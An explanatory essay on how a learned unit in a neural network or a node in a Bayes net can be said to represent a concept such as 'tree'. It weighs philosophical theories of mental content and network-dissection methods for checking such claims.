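# What makes a learned internal representation correspond to a concept, and how the correspondence can be checked

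## What are units, nodes, labels and concepts?

A machine-learning system computes many intermediate quantities between its input and its answer, and researchers often claim that one of them represents something in the world. For example, if a number inside an image classifier goes up whenever the picture contains a tree, someone might conclude that the number represents trees. Interpretability is the field that makes and tests such claims. They are made about both neural networks, whose internal quantities have no names, and probabilistic models, whose designers usually name every variable in advance. The quantities in neural networks lack names because people specify "how models learn, but not what they learn" (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

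### Hidden units

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, arranged in layers. An image classifier starts from the brightness of each pixel. An artificial neuron in the first layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

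Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and f is the fixed function. The result, a, is the neuron's activation for that picture, and it becomes one of the inputs to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the last layer's output agrees with the answers in the training data. The neurons between the input and the last layer are called hidden because the training data usually give no target values for them, but anyone who has the network's files can run a picture through it and read every activation. When an activation is above a threshold the researcher picks, people say that the neuron fires.

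A unit is any single scalar quantity inside a network that someone tests for meaning. The simplest example is the activation of one neuron. In image networks, a convolutional channel applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, and researchers often reduce the resulting grid of activations to one number. A unit can also be a weighted mix of many neurons, called a direction, or a feature from a dictionary learned by an auxiliary network.

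Barez and colleagues trace the practice of assigning meanings to units back to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a small network could learn neurons that encode recognisable features of the concepts in its data. In the same year, Hinton and others discussed how a network might spread one concept over several units, which raised doubts about interpreting single neurons. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus visualised what the layers of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, respond to, and found edges in the early layers and more complicated patterns in later ones. Other researchers then examined the neurons of text-processing networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length.

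The methods above only observe the network. A researcher can also intervene by setting an activation by hand, letting the rest of the network compute as usual, and comparing the new output with the original. Setting the activation to zero is called ablation. Suppose a unit fires on every picture of a forest, and ablating it shows that the classifier recognises forests just as well without it. Observation alone could not have shown this.

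### Bayes nets

A Bayes net (Bayesian network) is a compact way of writing down how probable every combination of several variables' values is. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, introduces the idea with the example of a garden path. The diagram has a node for each of five variables: the season, whether it rains, whether the sprinkler is on, whether the pavement is wet, and whether the pavement is slippery. The season takes four values and the others are true or false. Arrows run from season to rain and to sprinkler, from rain and sprinkler to wet, and from wet to slippery. No arrow runs from season to slippery, because the season affects slipperiness only through other variables, such as the wetness of the pavement.

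The arrows have an exact mathematical meaning. The probability of any full combination is a product with one factor per node, and each factor depends only on the nodes whose arrows point directly at that node:

P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) · P(rain | season) · P(sprinkler | season) · P(wet | rain, sprinkler) · P(slippery | wet)

The vertical bar reads "given". A plain table of all 64 combinations would need 63 separate numbers, while the product needs 17.

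If the arrows are causal, the model can also answer questions about actions. To work out what happens if someone turns the sprinkler on, Pearl deletes the arrow from season to sprinkler, drops the factor P(sprinkler | season), and sets the sprinkler to "on" in the remaining factors. An example with invented numbers shows why this differs from seeing the sprinkler on. Each season has probability 0.25. The sprinkler runs with probability 0.6 on a summer day, 0.2 in spring, and 0.1 in autumn and in winter. Rain has probability 0.1 in summer, 0.3 in spring, and 0.4 in autumn and in winter. Before any observation, the chance of rain is 0.3. Someone who sees the sprinkler running should raise the probability of summer from 0.25 to 0.6, which lowers the chance of rain to 0.2. Someone who turns the sprinkler on learns nothing about the season by doing so, and the chance of rain stays at 0.3.

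"Intervention" therefore has a slightly different sense in each kind of system. Ablating a neuron changes the network itself, while Pearl's operation is a prediction about the garden. This fits his description of a Bayes net as a model of the environment and a neural network as a model of the reasoning process.

A node is observed if it receives data and latent if it does not. If the householder has kept a diary of rain and sprinkler use, those two nodes are observed, and each receives data from a column of the diary. If nobody wrote down the season, the season node is latent, and the model has to infer its value from the other columns. A latent node can still be useful, but some calculations don't need its value. Pearl shows that records of rain, sprinkler use and wetness are enough to predict how turning on the sprinkler affects the wetness of the pavement, even without any record of the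 season.

### Taking the names off

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the five-node diagram seems transparent mostly because season, rain and sprinkler are easy words. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), he replaces every name in the diagram with a random string. A program that runs the model still computes the same thing, because the arithmetic doesn't use the names. He adds that the same code could model his sleep if the season stayed at the top and room temperature replaced sprinkler, exercise replaced rain, sleep quality replaced wetness, and the next day's productivity replaced slipperiness.

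The same invented numbers apply here. The chance of a warm bedroom in summer is 0.6, the chance that the sleeper exercises on a summer day is 0.1, and the other numbers carry across in the same way. Finding the bedroom warm lowers the chance of exercise from 0.3 to 0.2, but turning up the heating leaves it at 0.3.

Some structure does survive the renaming. One node still has four values, the arrows still run as they did, and this rules out many subjects the model might be about. But it rules out fewer than one might expect. The narrator of *Bayesian Networks Aren’t Necessarily Causal* has a table of probabilities for rain, sprinkler, wet and slippery, swaps the names for indexed symbols, and follows a textbook procedure for turning the table into a diagram. The procedure takes the variables one at a time, in whatever order the user likes. With wetness first and rain last, it produces arrows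 from wet pavement to sprinkler and from wet pavement and sprinkler to rain. There is no error in the arithmetic. The diagram gives the right chance of rain, one in four, and so does the sensible diagram that comes out of a different order. The narrator sees that something is wrong only after translating the symbols back into English. (The two diagrams do disagree about interventions. In the absurd one, keeping the pavement dry with a tarpaulin changes the chance of rain.)

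In the comments on *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal*, readers argued about whether the English variable names are needed. One pointed out that the absurd diagram takes nine numbers to specify and the sensible one eight, so someone who prefers simpler models would pick the right one without seeing the names. Another replied by renaming the variables, so that wet became camping, sprinkler became swimming, slippery became s'mores, and rain became tired. Now camping causes swimming, both cause tiredness, and the diagram with nine numbers is the correct one. Real records of camping trips would probably not produce this table, because swimming and tiredness go together in a way that sprinklers and rain in the table do not. But one can only make this objection if one knows that the columns record swimming and tiredness.

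Wentworth concludes that the renamed model "would have the same content", which is a stronger claim than he has demonstrated. The renaming leaves the computation unchanged, but content, in the sense of what a representation is about, may depend on more than the computation. If the data in one column come from a rain gauge, one could argue that the node is about rain whatever anyone calls it, and that the node in the same position in the sleep model is about exercise, even though the two programs are identical. On that view, the label contributes nothing to the content, and the mathematics alone does not determine it.

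The worry about names is much older than deep learning. Wentworth calls the labels "suggestively-named LISP tokens", after the programming language of much early AI research, and the complaint goes back to McDermott (1976), *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*. Drew McDermott was an AI researcher making fun of his own field, and he admitted to the faults he described. One was the "wishful mnemonic", which Ireson-Paine, in a later commentary also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, explains as naming a piece of a program after what its author would like it to do. McDermott's main example, quoted at length in Mitchell (2021), *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, is a programmer who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott says this programmer is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" and is the person most likely to be misled. He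 proposed calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

McDermott's paper spends three pages, by Ireson-Paine's count, on "is a", which programmers used for links between categories in their databases. A person who reads that an oak "is a" tree draws on everything they know about oaks and trees, while the program can use the link only in the ways its few lines of code specify. Mitchell argues that the names of modern tests mislead in the same way. A program can beat the human score on a dataset with "reading comprehension" in its title by exploiting statistical shortcuts, and headlines then report that computers read better than people.

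Wentworth says, half-jokingly, that it is lucky deep learning won out, because its units start without names that people could mistake for knowledge. Once a researcher looks at the images that activate a neuron most strongly and names it "tree detector", the neuron has a label just as a node does, and McDermott's remedy applies to it too.

### The tree detector

Wentworth's example of successful interpretability is a neuron that "robustly lights up specifically in response to trees", although he adds that single neurons are probably the wrong place to look. He also claims that a node labelled "tree" is exactly as hard to check as such a neuron. Judging that claim requires knowing what checking involves.

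Suppose a researcher has a candidate neuron and a stack of pictures, and wants to score it. The score needs an answer key, and there is more than one to choose from. The researcher could go by which pictures really show trees, by some botanical standard. Or the key could be what people count as a tree. The third option is the labels in a dataset, that is, the words that paid annotators attached to each picture. (A dataset label differs from the label on a node. Training often uses dataset labels as its targets, so they can shape the weights, while the name on a node does nothing.)

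For an oak in a field the three keys agree. They come apart in cases like these, where the last column describes one imaginary but ordinary dataset:

| Picture | Botanical standard: a woody trunk that thickens over the years | Everyday category | Dataset label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palm | Not a tree | Tree | "Palm", a separate label |
| Oak sapling | Tree, if a young one | Tree, with some hesitation | "Plant" |
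| Plastic Christmas tree | Not a tree | Tree, in ordinary speech | "Tree" |

Each entry is debatable. A botanist with a looser standard would count palms as trees, and most people would agree, if pressed, that the plastic tree is not a real one. Annotators also make plain mistakes, such as failing to label trees in the background of a street scene, so the dataset differs from both other keys even on clear cases.

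The choice of key can change the score a lot. For example, a set of a hundred pictures might contain seventy full-grown oaks and ten of each kind in the table. A neuron that fires on the oaks, palms and plastic trees but not on the saplings fires 90 times. Of those firings, 70 are correct by the botanical standard (78 per cent), 80 by the dataset labels (89 per cent), and all 90 by everyday usage, where the neuron's only error is missing the saplings. So a report that a unit "matches trees at 89 per cent" is incomplete unless it includes the key. A concept is the category that someone claims a unit or node stands for, and the report needs to specify that too, because "tree" with palms and "tree" without them are different concepts.

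Correspondence is the relation between a unit or node and its concept. It raises two questions. The first is what the relation consists of. For example, what would have to be true of a neuron for it to stand for trees, so that firing at a plastic tree counts as a mistake and not as a correct response to a wider category of tree-shaped things? The second is how anyone could check that the relation holds. Counting the neuron's firings against an answer key is an attempt to answer the second question, but how much the count proves depends on the answer to the first.

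## What would make an internal state stand for trees?

Since the 1970s, philosophers of mind have tried to explain what makes a brain state about something in the world. Their accounts refer mostly to causes, correlations and histories, so they can also apply to a hidden unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reviews the accounts based on causation, which have the most trouble explaining error, and finds that none has won general agreement.

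Suppose that a network sorts photographs by what they show, and that "tree" is one of its possible answers. One of its hidden units fires on trees in leaf, on green hedges and on plastic trees, but not on bare winter trees. To keep things simple, each picture shows only one thing, and "tree" means a living tree, so the plastic ones don't count. Here is an invented set of 1,000 pictures:

| What the picture shows | Number of pictures | Does the unit fire? |
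|---|---|---|
| Tree in leaf | 400 | Yes |
| Bare winter tree | 100 | No |
| Green hedge | 80 | Yes |
| Plastic tree | 20 | Yes |
| Something else | 400 | No |

Whether this unit's response to hedges is a mistake depends on what the unit represents, which can't be determined from the table. Most people would call it a tree detector that makes some mistakes, but if it represents green foliage, its response to hedges is correct.

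### Information and the disjunction problem

Fred Dretske's account of 1981 builds on the sense in which smoke carries information about fire. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, summarise his definition: under certain background conditions, a state carries a piece of information exactly when it makes that information certain, with a probability of 1. The unit fires on 500 pictures, and 400 of them show trees:

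P(tree | unit fires) = 400/500 = 0.8

Given the firing, the probability that the picture shows a tree in leaf, a hedge or a plastic tree is 1. So the firing carries that information, but not the information that there is a tree.

A looser standard uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. Half the pictures show trees, so the uncertainty about trees starts at 1 bit. Someone who knows whether the unit fired puts the chance of a tree at either 0.8 or 0.2, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The unit therefore carries about 0.28 bits about trees, but the full bit about the mixed category "tree in leaf, hedge or plastic tree".

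The mixed category fits better by both standards, which is an instance of what Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose that the content of a unit is whatever reliably makes it fire. Hedges reliably make this unit fire, so its content includes hedges, and firing at a hedge is correct. The same reasoning turns every other apparent false alarm, such as firing at a plastic tree, into a correct response. *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor, adds a second problem: not every cat causes the mental symbol for cats. Similarly, the unit in the example doesn't fire at bare winter trees, but this is no longer a miss if its content is trees in leaf rather than all trees. However strongly the unit correlates with trees, the correlation alone gives no reason to call the exceptions mistakes.

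One reply, something like what the philosopher Dennis Stampe proposed in 1977, is to count only what happens under normal conditions. For example, twelve rings in a stump mean that the tree was twelve years old, as long as the weather was normal while it grew. This might rule out a bush that sets off the unit in thick fog, but not the hedges, which set it off in perfect light. Fodor also objected that even if only trees set off the unit in good light, it might mean "tree in good light", or it might mean something different in bad light.

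Dretske replied that a state can acquire the function of indicating something. Feser (2010), summarising Dretske's later essay on misrepresentation, gives the example of a faulty doorbell that rings by itself. The ring still means that someone is at the button, because the bell's function is to indicate this. People gave the doorbell its function, while a brain state might get one from learning. On this view, what a state indicates at the end of the learning period becomes its content, and later false alarms count as errors.

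One of Fodor's two objections was that learning has no clear end. This is less of a problem for an image classifier, since engineers stop changing its weights at a definite point. It is more of a problem for language models, which go through several stages of training with different objectives, as Harding (2023) points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*.

The other objection applies to both. Suppose the training pictures contained no hedges or plastic trees. By the end of training, firing indicated both trees and green foliage with certainty. If a hedge had appeared on the last day of training, the unit would have fired at it, so one could just as well conclude that the unit learned "tree or hedge". Appealing to the fact that the people who ran the training had trees in mind uses the content of human thoughts to explain content, which Dretske and Fodor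 were trying to avoid. An engineer doesn't need to avoid this and can let human purposes fix the function, as they do for the doorbell. But the engineers only decided what the network's final answers should be, and didn't assign a function to this particular hidden unit.

So on the information account, the unit's content is the mixed category, and its response to the hedge is not an error. The learning period makes that response an error only if something else selects trees over foliage as the content. In *Naturalizing Semantics*, a dissertation on both philosophers, Slater similarly concludes that Dretske's appeal to learning does not establish that misrepresentation is possible.

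### Why the tree and not the pixels?

A separate difficulty, which philosophers call the distality problem, is determining which cause of a unit's firing, near or distant, the unit represents. A tree reflects light into a camera, the camera stores an array of pixel values, the network computes on the array, and the unit fires. The tree and each step after it correlate with the firing, so the unit could represent any of them. In an animal, the candidates include the pattern of light on the retina.

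After training, the network's weights are fixed and its only input is pixels, so the pixels alone determine whether the unit fires. Let S be the set of all pixel arrays that make it fire. Whenever the unit fires, the array is in S, whether an oak, a hedge or a lamp-post set it off. No category of things in the world can therefore correlate with the firing better than S does, and if the unit stands for S, it is never wrong.

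A researcher who keeps revising a unit's label to fit its activity better ("tree", then "tree in leaf", then "green leafy texture at this scale") may end up just restating when the unit fires. Each revision improves the fit but leaves fewer cases in which the unit could be wrong.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory starts from the thought that a fox can set off someone's "dog" state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped setting it off, there would be nothing for the fox to be mistaken for. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the theory, a unit stands for trees if it meets three conditions:

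1. It is a law that trees cause the unit to fire.
2. If anything else causes it to fire, this depends on the fact that trees do, and the dependence does not run the other way.
3. The dependence holds at a given moment, so that breaking the link from trees would break the other links at once.

Suppose the layers before the unit respond to green leafy texture, and both trees and hedges fire the unit through that response. Altering those layers so that trees no longer fire the unit would also stop hedges from firing it, and vice versa. Because the dependence runs both ways, the second condition fails, and the unit stands for neither trees nor hedges. The encyclopedia describes the same result for jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once could not tell apart and called jade.

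Green leafy texture fits Fodor's conditions better. Trees and hedges fire the unit only because it responds to that texture. If all the world's trees turned blue, they would stop firing the unit, but it would still respond to green leafy texture. On his account, then, the unit's content is the texture, and firing for a hedge is not an error. Since the texture is a feature of the image, the distality problem also returns.

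The third condition rules out the objection that the unit responds to this texture only because responding to trees helped in training, since that is a fact about history. Fodor needed this condition because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes the dogs salivate only because food did so earlier, but the salivation doesn't mean food.

A more realistic unit might respond to trees through several features, such as foliage, bark and the outline of a crown. The link from foliage to the unit is then no longer fundamental, because trees would still activate the unit through their bark if that link were broken. The link from trees isn't fundamental either, because if trees looked different, they could stop activating the unit while it still responded to the same textures and outlines. The encyclopedia concludes that in such a case there may be no fundamental law, and so no content.

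Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, also object that a microelectrode can make a neuron fire whether or not dogs make it fire, which violates the second condition. Anyone with access to a network's activations can do the equivalent by setting a unit's value directly. If such interventions count, hardly any unit will satisfy the theory.

### What the unit is for

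A column of mercury responds to both temperature and air pressure. In a thermometer it measures temperature, but people could use the same column as a pressure gauge. The encyclopedia's example suggests that what a device measures depends on its function as well as on causation. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed accounts in which natural selection determines the function. If rabbits with a certain neuron freeze when a dog is near, and therefore survive and pass the neuron on, then the neuron has the function of signalling dogs. According to L'Hôte (2009), the main advantage of such accounts over causal theories like Fodor's is that they allow for misrepresentation.

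In a network, training takes the place of natural selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training language models meets the requirement that representations emerge from a selective process. Fodor doubted that evolution could act on anything as fine as a single neuron's response to dogs. That doubt applies less to networks, because training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the error.

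It is still unclear what training selected the unit for. Critics raised the same question about the rabbits, whose neuron responds to anything that looks like a dog. Defenders replied that dogs eat rabbits and dog-lookalikes do not, so dogs explain why the neuron spread. The critics answered that if the neuron's content is whatever explains its spread, that content might be "predator with such and such characteristics".

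The tree unit raises the same question, but we can inspect its training history. If the training set contained hedges labelled "hedge", firing at them pushed the network towards a wrong answer. The unit survived because it fired at trees, despite also firing at hedges, so firing at a hedge is an error. If the training set contained no hedges, firing at trees and firing at green foliage explain the unit's survival equally well. If annotators labelled plastic trees "tree", firing at those helped too, so the unit's content includes them. Training rewards agreement with the labels, so a function that comes from training will reflect how the annotators applied them.

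Whether the hedge counts as an error also depends on which part of the system determines the function. Millikan looks at the part that consumes a signal. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with monkeys that climb trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. Climbing a tree makes sense if there is a leopard, so the first call means leopard. In the network, the later layers consume the unit's signal and respond by raising the score for "tree". This response is right when the picture shows a tree, or at least something that the labels count as one, so the hedge is an error by this standard.

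Neander looks at the part of the system that produces the signal. The earlier layers respond to leafy things, and when they respond to a hedge they are working as they did in training. Harding notes that Neander-style accounts usually deny that a system misrepresents when it works properly and only the environment is unfavourable. On this view, the content is something like "green leafy thing", so the response to the hedge is correct. An error would require a malfunction, such as a hardware fault that makes the unit fire at a lamp-post.

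Neander also replies to the distality problem, arguing roughly that a system responds to the pattern on the retina as a means of responding to the thing in front of it, and not the reverse, so the content is the thing. But critics have imagined a toad that catches only red insects, because red insects contain the potassium it needs. By the same reasoning, the toad responds to redness as a means of responding to potassium, so its brain state would mean "potassium-rich snack". For the tree unit, this reasoning would change the content from "green leafy thing" to "tree", or even to "picture that an annotator called a tree". *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* cites more than a dozen attempts to remove this kind of indeterminacy, but still lists it among the objections that nobody has satisfactorily answered.

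The bare winter trees are a different case, because the unit doesn't fire and later layers get no signal from it. If this unit is the network's only means of recognising trees, it has failed to perform its function. But if another unit detects bare branches, training may have selected this one only for detecting trees in leaf, and then it shouldn't be expected to fire in winter.

### Correspondence and use

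Shea's account combines several of these ideas. In his view, internal states represent the world when they stand in an exploitable relation to it and interact in internal processes that serve a task or function. Natural selection or learning can stabilise the task. The exploitable relation can be a correlation, as with the tree unit, or a structural correspondence, as with a map, where distances between points mirror distances between places.

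A single unit has little structure that could mirror anything. Correspondence needs several states, such as patterns of activity for oak, beech, spruce and hedge, with closer patterns for more similar plants. An experiment by Patel and Pavlick, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025), illustrates this kind of evidence for colour. They gave a language model sixty examples pairing numerical colour codes with colour names, all from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34 per cent of the time. They then rotated the whole colour space, which gave each code a new name but preserved the relations between colours. The model scored 36 per cent, against 13 per cent when the pairs were random. Memorised pairs would not explain the score after rotation, so the model probably used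 the structure of the space. The scores don't show which internal states contain that structure. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that we should not expect a single answer, because a network may use several vehicles and formats of representation at once.

The tree unit correlates with trees, foliage and the pixel set S. On Shea's account, the content of the unit on its own is whichever of these helps explain how the network succeeds at its task. If the task is to recognise trees, the correlation with trees explains the successes, and firing at a hedge is an error. This also answers the distality problem, because a pixel array's membership in S explains why the unit fired but not why firing was useful.

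The same unit could have different content in another network. Suppose a city trains a network to estimate how much greenery each street has, and one of its units has exactly the same weights. In that network, the unit's response to the hedge is correct. This bears on Wentworth's renaming argument, because the computation up to the unit is the same in both networks, but the content differs because training has stabilised the unit to do something different in each.

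The account depends heavily on how the task is described. A classifier trained only on stored photographs and their labels could be described as recognising trees or as predicting labels for photographs. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a similar question about language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. According to Harding, they hold that a model's states can be about something other than language only if its task involves the world. Harding avoids the issue by stipulating the task.

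### Applying the accounts to networks

Researchers who study brains and networks often use the word "representation" without choosing among these accounts. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts these researchers' uses of the word into three levels: representations as information, as usable and as used.

If representing something only requires carrying information about it, an internal state represents everything it statistically depends on, unless the dependence is spurious. The tree unit then represents trees, foliage and pixels at once, without misrepresenting any of them. Baker and colleagues illustrate this lack of misrepresentation with glasses that flip a person's view. The wearer reaches to the wrong side of an object, but their visual system carries as much information about the object's location as anyone else's.

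At the level of usability, the information must also be relevant to a goal, or in a format that some later process could use. Adding a goal makes it possible again for a representation to be wrong. Baker and colleagues imagine a brain area for faces that responds identically to faces and to face-like electrical outlets. Judged only by the information it carries, the area represents "face or outlet". If its task is to identify other people, it misrepresents the outlet. The same argument applies to the tree unit, with a hedge in place of the outlet. However, the researcher supplies the task, and Baker and colleagues admit that nothing at this level can settle a disagreement about which task is right.

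At the level of use, the state must affect what the system does. Changing the stimulus can give indirect evidence of this. In some studies, frogs reportedly tried to catch cardboard cutouts with the shape and movement of a worm just as they would catch worms. This suggests that prey capture uses only the features that worms and cutouts share. Similarly, if swapping a tree for a hedge leaves the network's answer unchanged, the network probably relies on what they have in common. However, Baker and colleagues say that what the frog's state represents is still in dispute.

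They also separate misrepresentation from misuse. The glasses leave the information intact, but the person misuses it when reaching. One could likewise say that the unit correctly represents the hedge's green foliage and the later layers wrongly classify the hedge as a tree. The network's answer is wrong on either description, so counting wrong answers won't show whether the error arose in the unit or in the later layers.

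Harding's three criteria come closest to a procedure. They apply to a pattern of activations across all the inputs of a task:

- Information: the pattern bears information about the property.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations on a particular input to misrepresent the property.

Harding presents these criteria as building blocks that many philosophers accept, not as a strict definition. Researchers can test for information by training a probe, and test for use by removing the information and seeing whether performance suffers. The third criterion, that misrepresentation must be possible, is included because people want to explain failures as well as successes. Harding's example is a language model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher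 might suggest that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb, which only makes sense if the model can misrepresent a word's part of speech. For Harding, a representation is incorrect if it leads the later part of the system to process an input as though it had a property it lacks. If the unit leads later layers to treat the hedge as a tree, it misrepresents the hedge. This view is closer to Millikan's than to Neander's.

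*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same criteria to a small network that compares pairs of inputs. The network treats two different inputs as the same and gives the wrong answer. The paper says it is natural to call this misrepresentation, and suggests more tentatively that the misrepresentation helps explain the wrong answer. This example is clearer than the tree unit because the task defines exactly when two inputs are the same.

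Yetman agrees with Harding about information and mostly about use, but rejects the third criterion. He proposes that an internal state represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in the surroundings don't disrupt it.

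Yetman's argument against the third criterion uses a map of Toronto. With the same map, a driver who reads it properly will reliably arrive and one who holds it upside down will reliably get lost. And if a map gets only the highways right, a driver who stays on them will do as well as one with a perfect map. Accuracy is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for success, so he sees no need to include misrepresentation in a test for whether something is a representation.

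The examples show that errors in a representation and errors in behaviour can occur separately, but Harding's criterion requires only that misrepresentation be possible. The map with the wrong side streets meets it, since those streets are wrong only if the map represents Toronto rather than whatever its lines happen to match. The criterion matters most in cases like the tree unit. By Yetman's conditions, the unit might represent both trees and green foliage, since it carries information about both and the network's answers may be robustly related to both. The unit's response to the hedge would then be an error if its content is trees, but correct if its content is green foliage. This may not be a problem for Yetman, who wants to establish only that language models represent something and stays neutral on what. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also leaves the criterion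 out, as redundant for its own account of beliefs. But saying that a unit stands for trees assigns it a particular content, and that requires knowing what would count as a mistake.

### The green-pixel detector

In the comments under Wentworth's 2022 post, he and a commenter disagree about whether a tree detector that fails in some conditions can be called interpretable. The commenter describes a hand-written detector that relies on green pixels. Anyone who reads the code can predict that it will fail in deciduous forests in autumn and winter. The commenter calls it interpretable but not robust, and argues that interpretability matters because it lets people see why a detector might be wrong. Wentworth replies that he would call it "not interpretable", because the interpretation of it as a tree detector is wrong. He argues that people will get into trouble if they read an internal quantity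 as representing something it doesn't robustly track. The commenter answers that all systems have failure modes, and that a tree detector that works only in daylight is perfectly usable.

Wentworth and the commenter agree about what the code does and when it fails. On the information account or Fodor's, the detector stands for green pixels, so it never makes a mistake and "tree" is the wrong name for it. This supports Wentworth, who allows in a parenthesis that the detector may be uninterpretable only as a representation of trees. But the commenter's claim that it "won't work" in autumn assumes that its job is to find trees. The programmer did give it that job, so on a function account it is a tree detector that makes many mistakes.

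Wentworth's rule makes content depend on reliability, which is too strict as a general account. Baker and colleagues point out that an animal may do well to overreact to signs of a predator, because fleeing from nothing is much less harmful than failing to flee a real one. Its alarm state could represent predators even if most alarms were false. The rule is more sensible as advice about when to trust a label. Someone who relies on a tree detector in November needs to know how often it is right, whatever its function.

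### What a test would have to check

Counting a unit's firings against an answer key bears on all of these accounts, but for most of them a test would have to check other things too:

| Account | What to check |
|---|---|
| Information (Dretske) | How probable a tree is when the unit fires, and whether another category fits the firings better. With a learning period, also what made the unit fire by the end of training. |
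| Asymmetric dependence (Fodor) | Whether removing the response to trees also removes the response to hedges, but not the reverse. The same comparison for textures and pixel patterns. |
| Function of the producer (Neander) | Which features training selected the earlier layers to respond to, and whether those layers are working as they did in training. |
| Function of the consumer (Millikan) | What the later layers do when the unit fires, and which circumstances made this response pay off in training. |
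| Exploitable relation and task (Shea) | What task training has stabilised, whether later processing exploits the correlation or correspondence, and whether its link to trees explains success at the task. |
| Harding's criteria | Whether the activations carry information about trees, whether the network uses it for the task, and whether the later layers can end up treating something else as a tree. |
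| Yetman's conditions | Whether the network can exploit the information, whether the unit has a causal role in tree-related behaviour, and whether this behaviour survives small changes in conditions. |

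## What do the tree units found in real networks do?

Real image networks contain units much like Wentworth's tree detector, and researchers have both scored such units against an answer key and switched them off to see what changes. The first detailed study to do both was *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues at MIT, 2018), which examined networks that generate pictures. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) added a network that classifies them. Both papers tested whether a unit that activates on trees has a causal role in the network or only correlates with trees.

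Members of the same group had reported object units earlier, in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014). They studied a network that had learned from 2.4 million photographs to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each unit, they showed paid workers the 60 pictures that activated it most and asked what these had in common. The training labels named only scenes, yet many units responded to lamps, people or buildings. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how well the object helps to tell scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appears in pictures (0.54). This fits the accounts on which a unit gets its function from training, because training on scenes would favour units for objects that identify scenes.

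### How network dissection names a unit

Asking people about every unit is slow. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the work by comparing units with pictures in which people had already outlined objects, materials and so on. The 2020 study replaced most of this hand labelling with a segmentation model, a separate network trained to mark the pixels belonging to each kind of thing.

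The network under study was VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, trained on 1.8 million photographs to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Its last convolutional layer has 512 units, and each produces a 14-by-14 grid of activations for every picture. Dissecting one unit takes five steps:

1. Run pictures that the network didn't see in training through it, and enlarge the unit's grid so that it can be laid over the picture.
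2. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 1 per cent of all positions in all pictures. The unit counts as active wherever it is above this level.
3. Run the segmentation model on the same pictures to get a mask for each of 1,825 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours.
4. For each concept, count the positions where the unit is active and the concept is present, and divide by the positions where at least one of these holds. This is the IoU.
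5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU. If even that is below 4 per cent, the unit doesn't count as a match.

Units in the last layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The objects included trees, though nobody had taught the network that concept.

A unit's name is only the best match on the list of concepts. A unit that responds to something missing from the list gets either no name or the name of something related. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives the corner of a room as an example of a concept the method would miss. A unit for something very specific, such as the leg of a wooden stool, may also score too low on "chair" to count as a match.

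### Why the scores look low

A pass mark of 4 per cent sounds very lax, but an IoU of 100 per cent is usually impossible here. Suppose trees fill 10 per cent of all positions. The unit is active on only 1 per cent, so even if every active position lies on a tree, the overlap is 1 per cent of positions and the union is 10 per cent. The IoU is then 10 per cent, and it can't go higher. In general, if the unit is active on a share a of positions and the concept fills a share c:

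IoU ≤ min(a, c) / max(a, c)

The ceiling also affects how much a given score proves, as the table shows for a unit active on 1 per cent of positions.

| Share of positions the concept fills | Highest possible IoU | Share of active positions that must lie on the concept to reach 4 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 20% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 100% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 10% | 42% |
| 30% | 3.3% | Impossible |

If a unit were active at random positions, the share of those positions that fell on the concept would equal the number in the first column. Every passing score in the table is therefore well above chance, but a unit can pass for a rare concept even when more than nine-tenths of its active positions fall outside it. A unit for something that fills 30 per cent of the pictures could never pass, however good it was.

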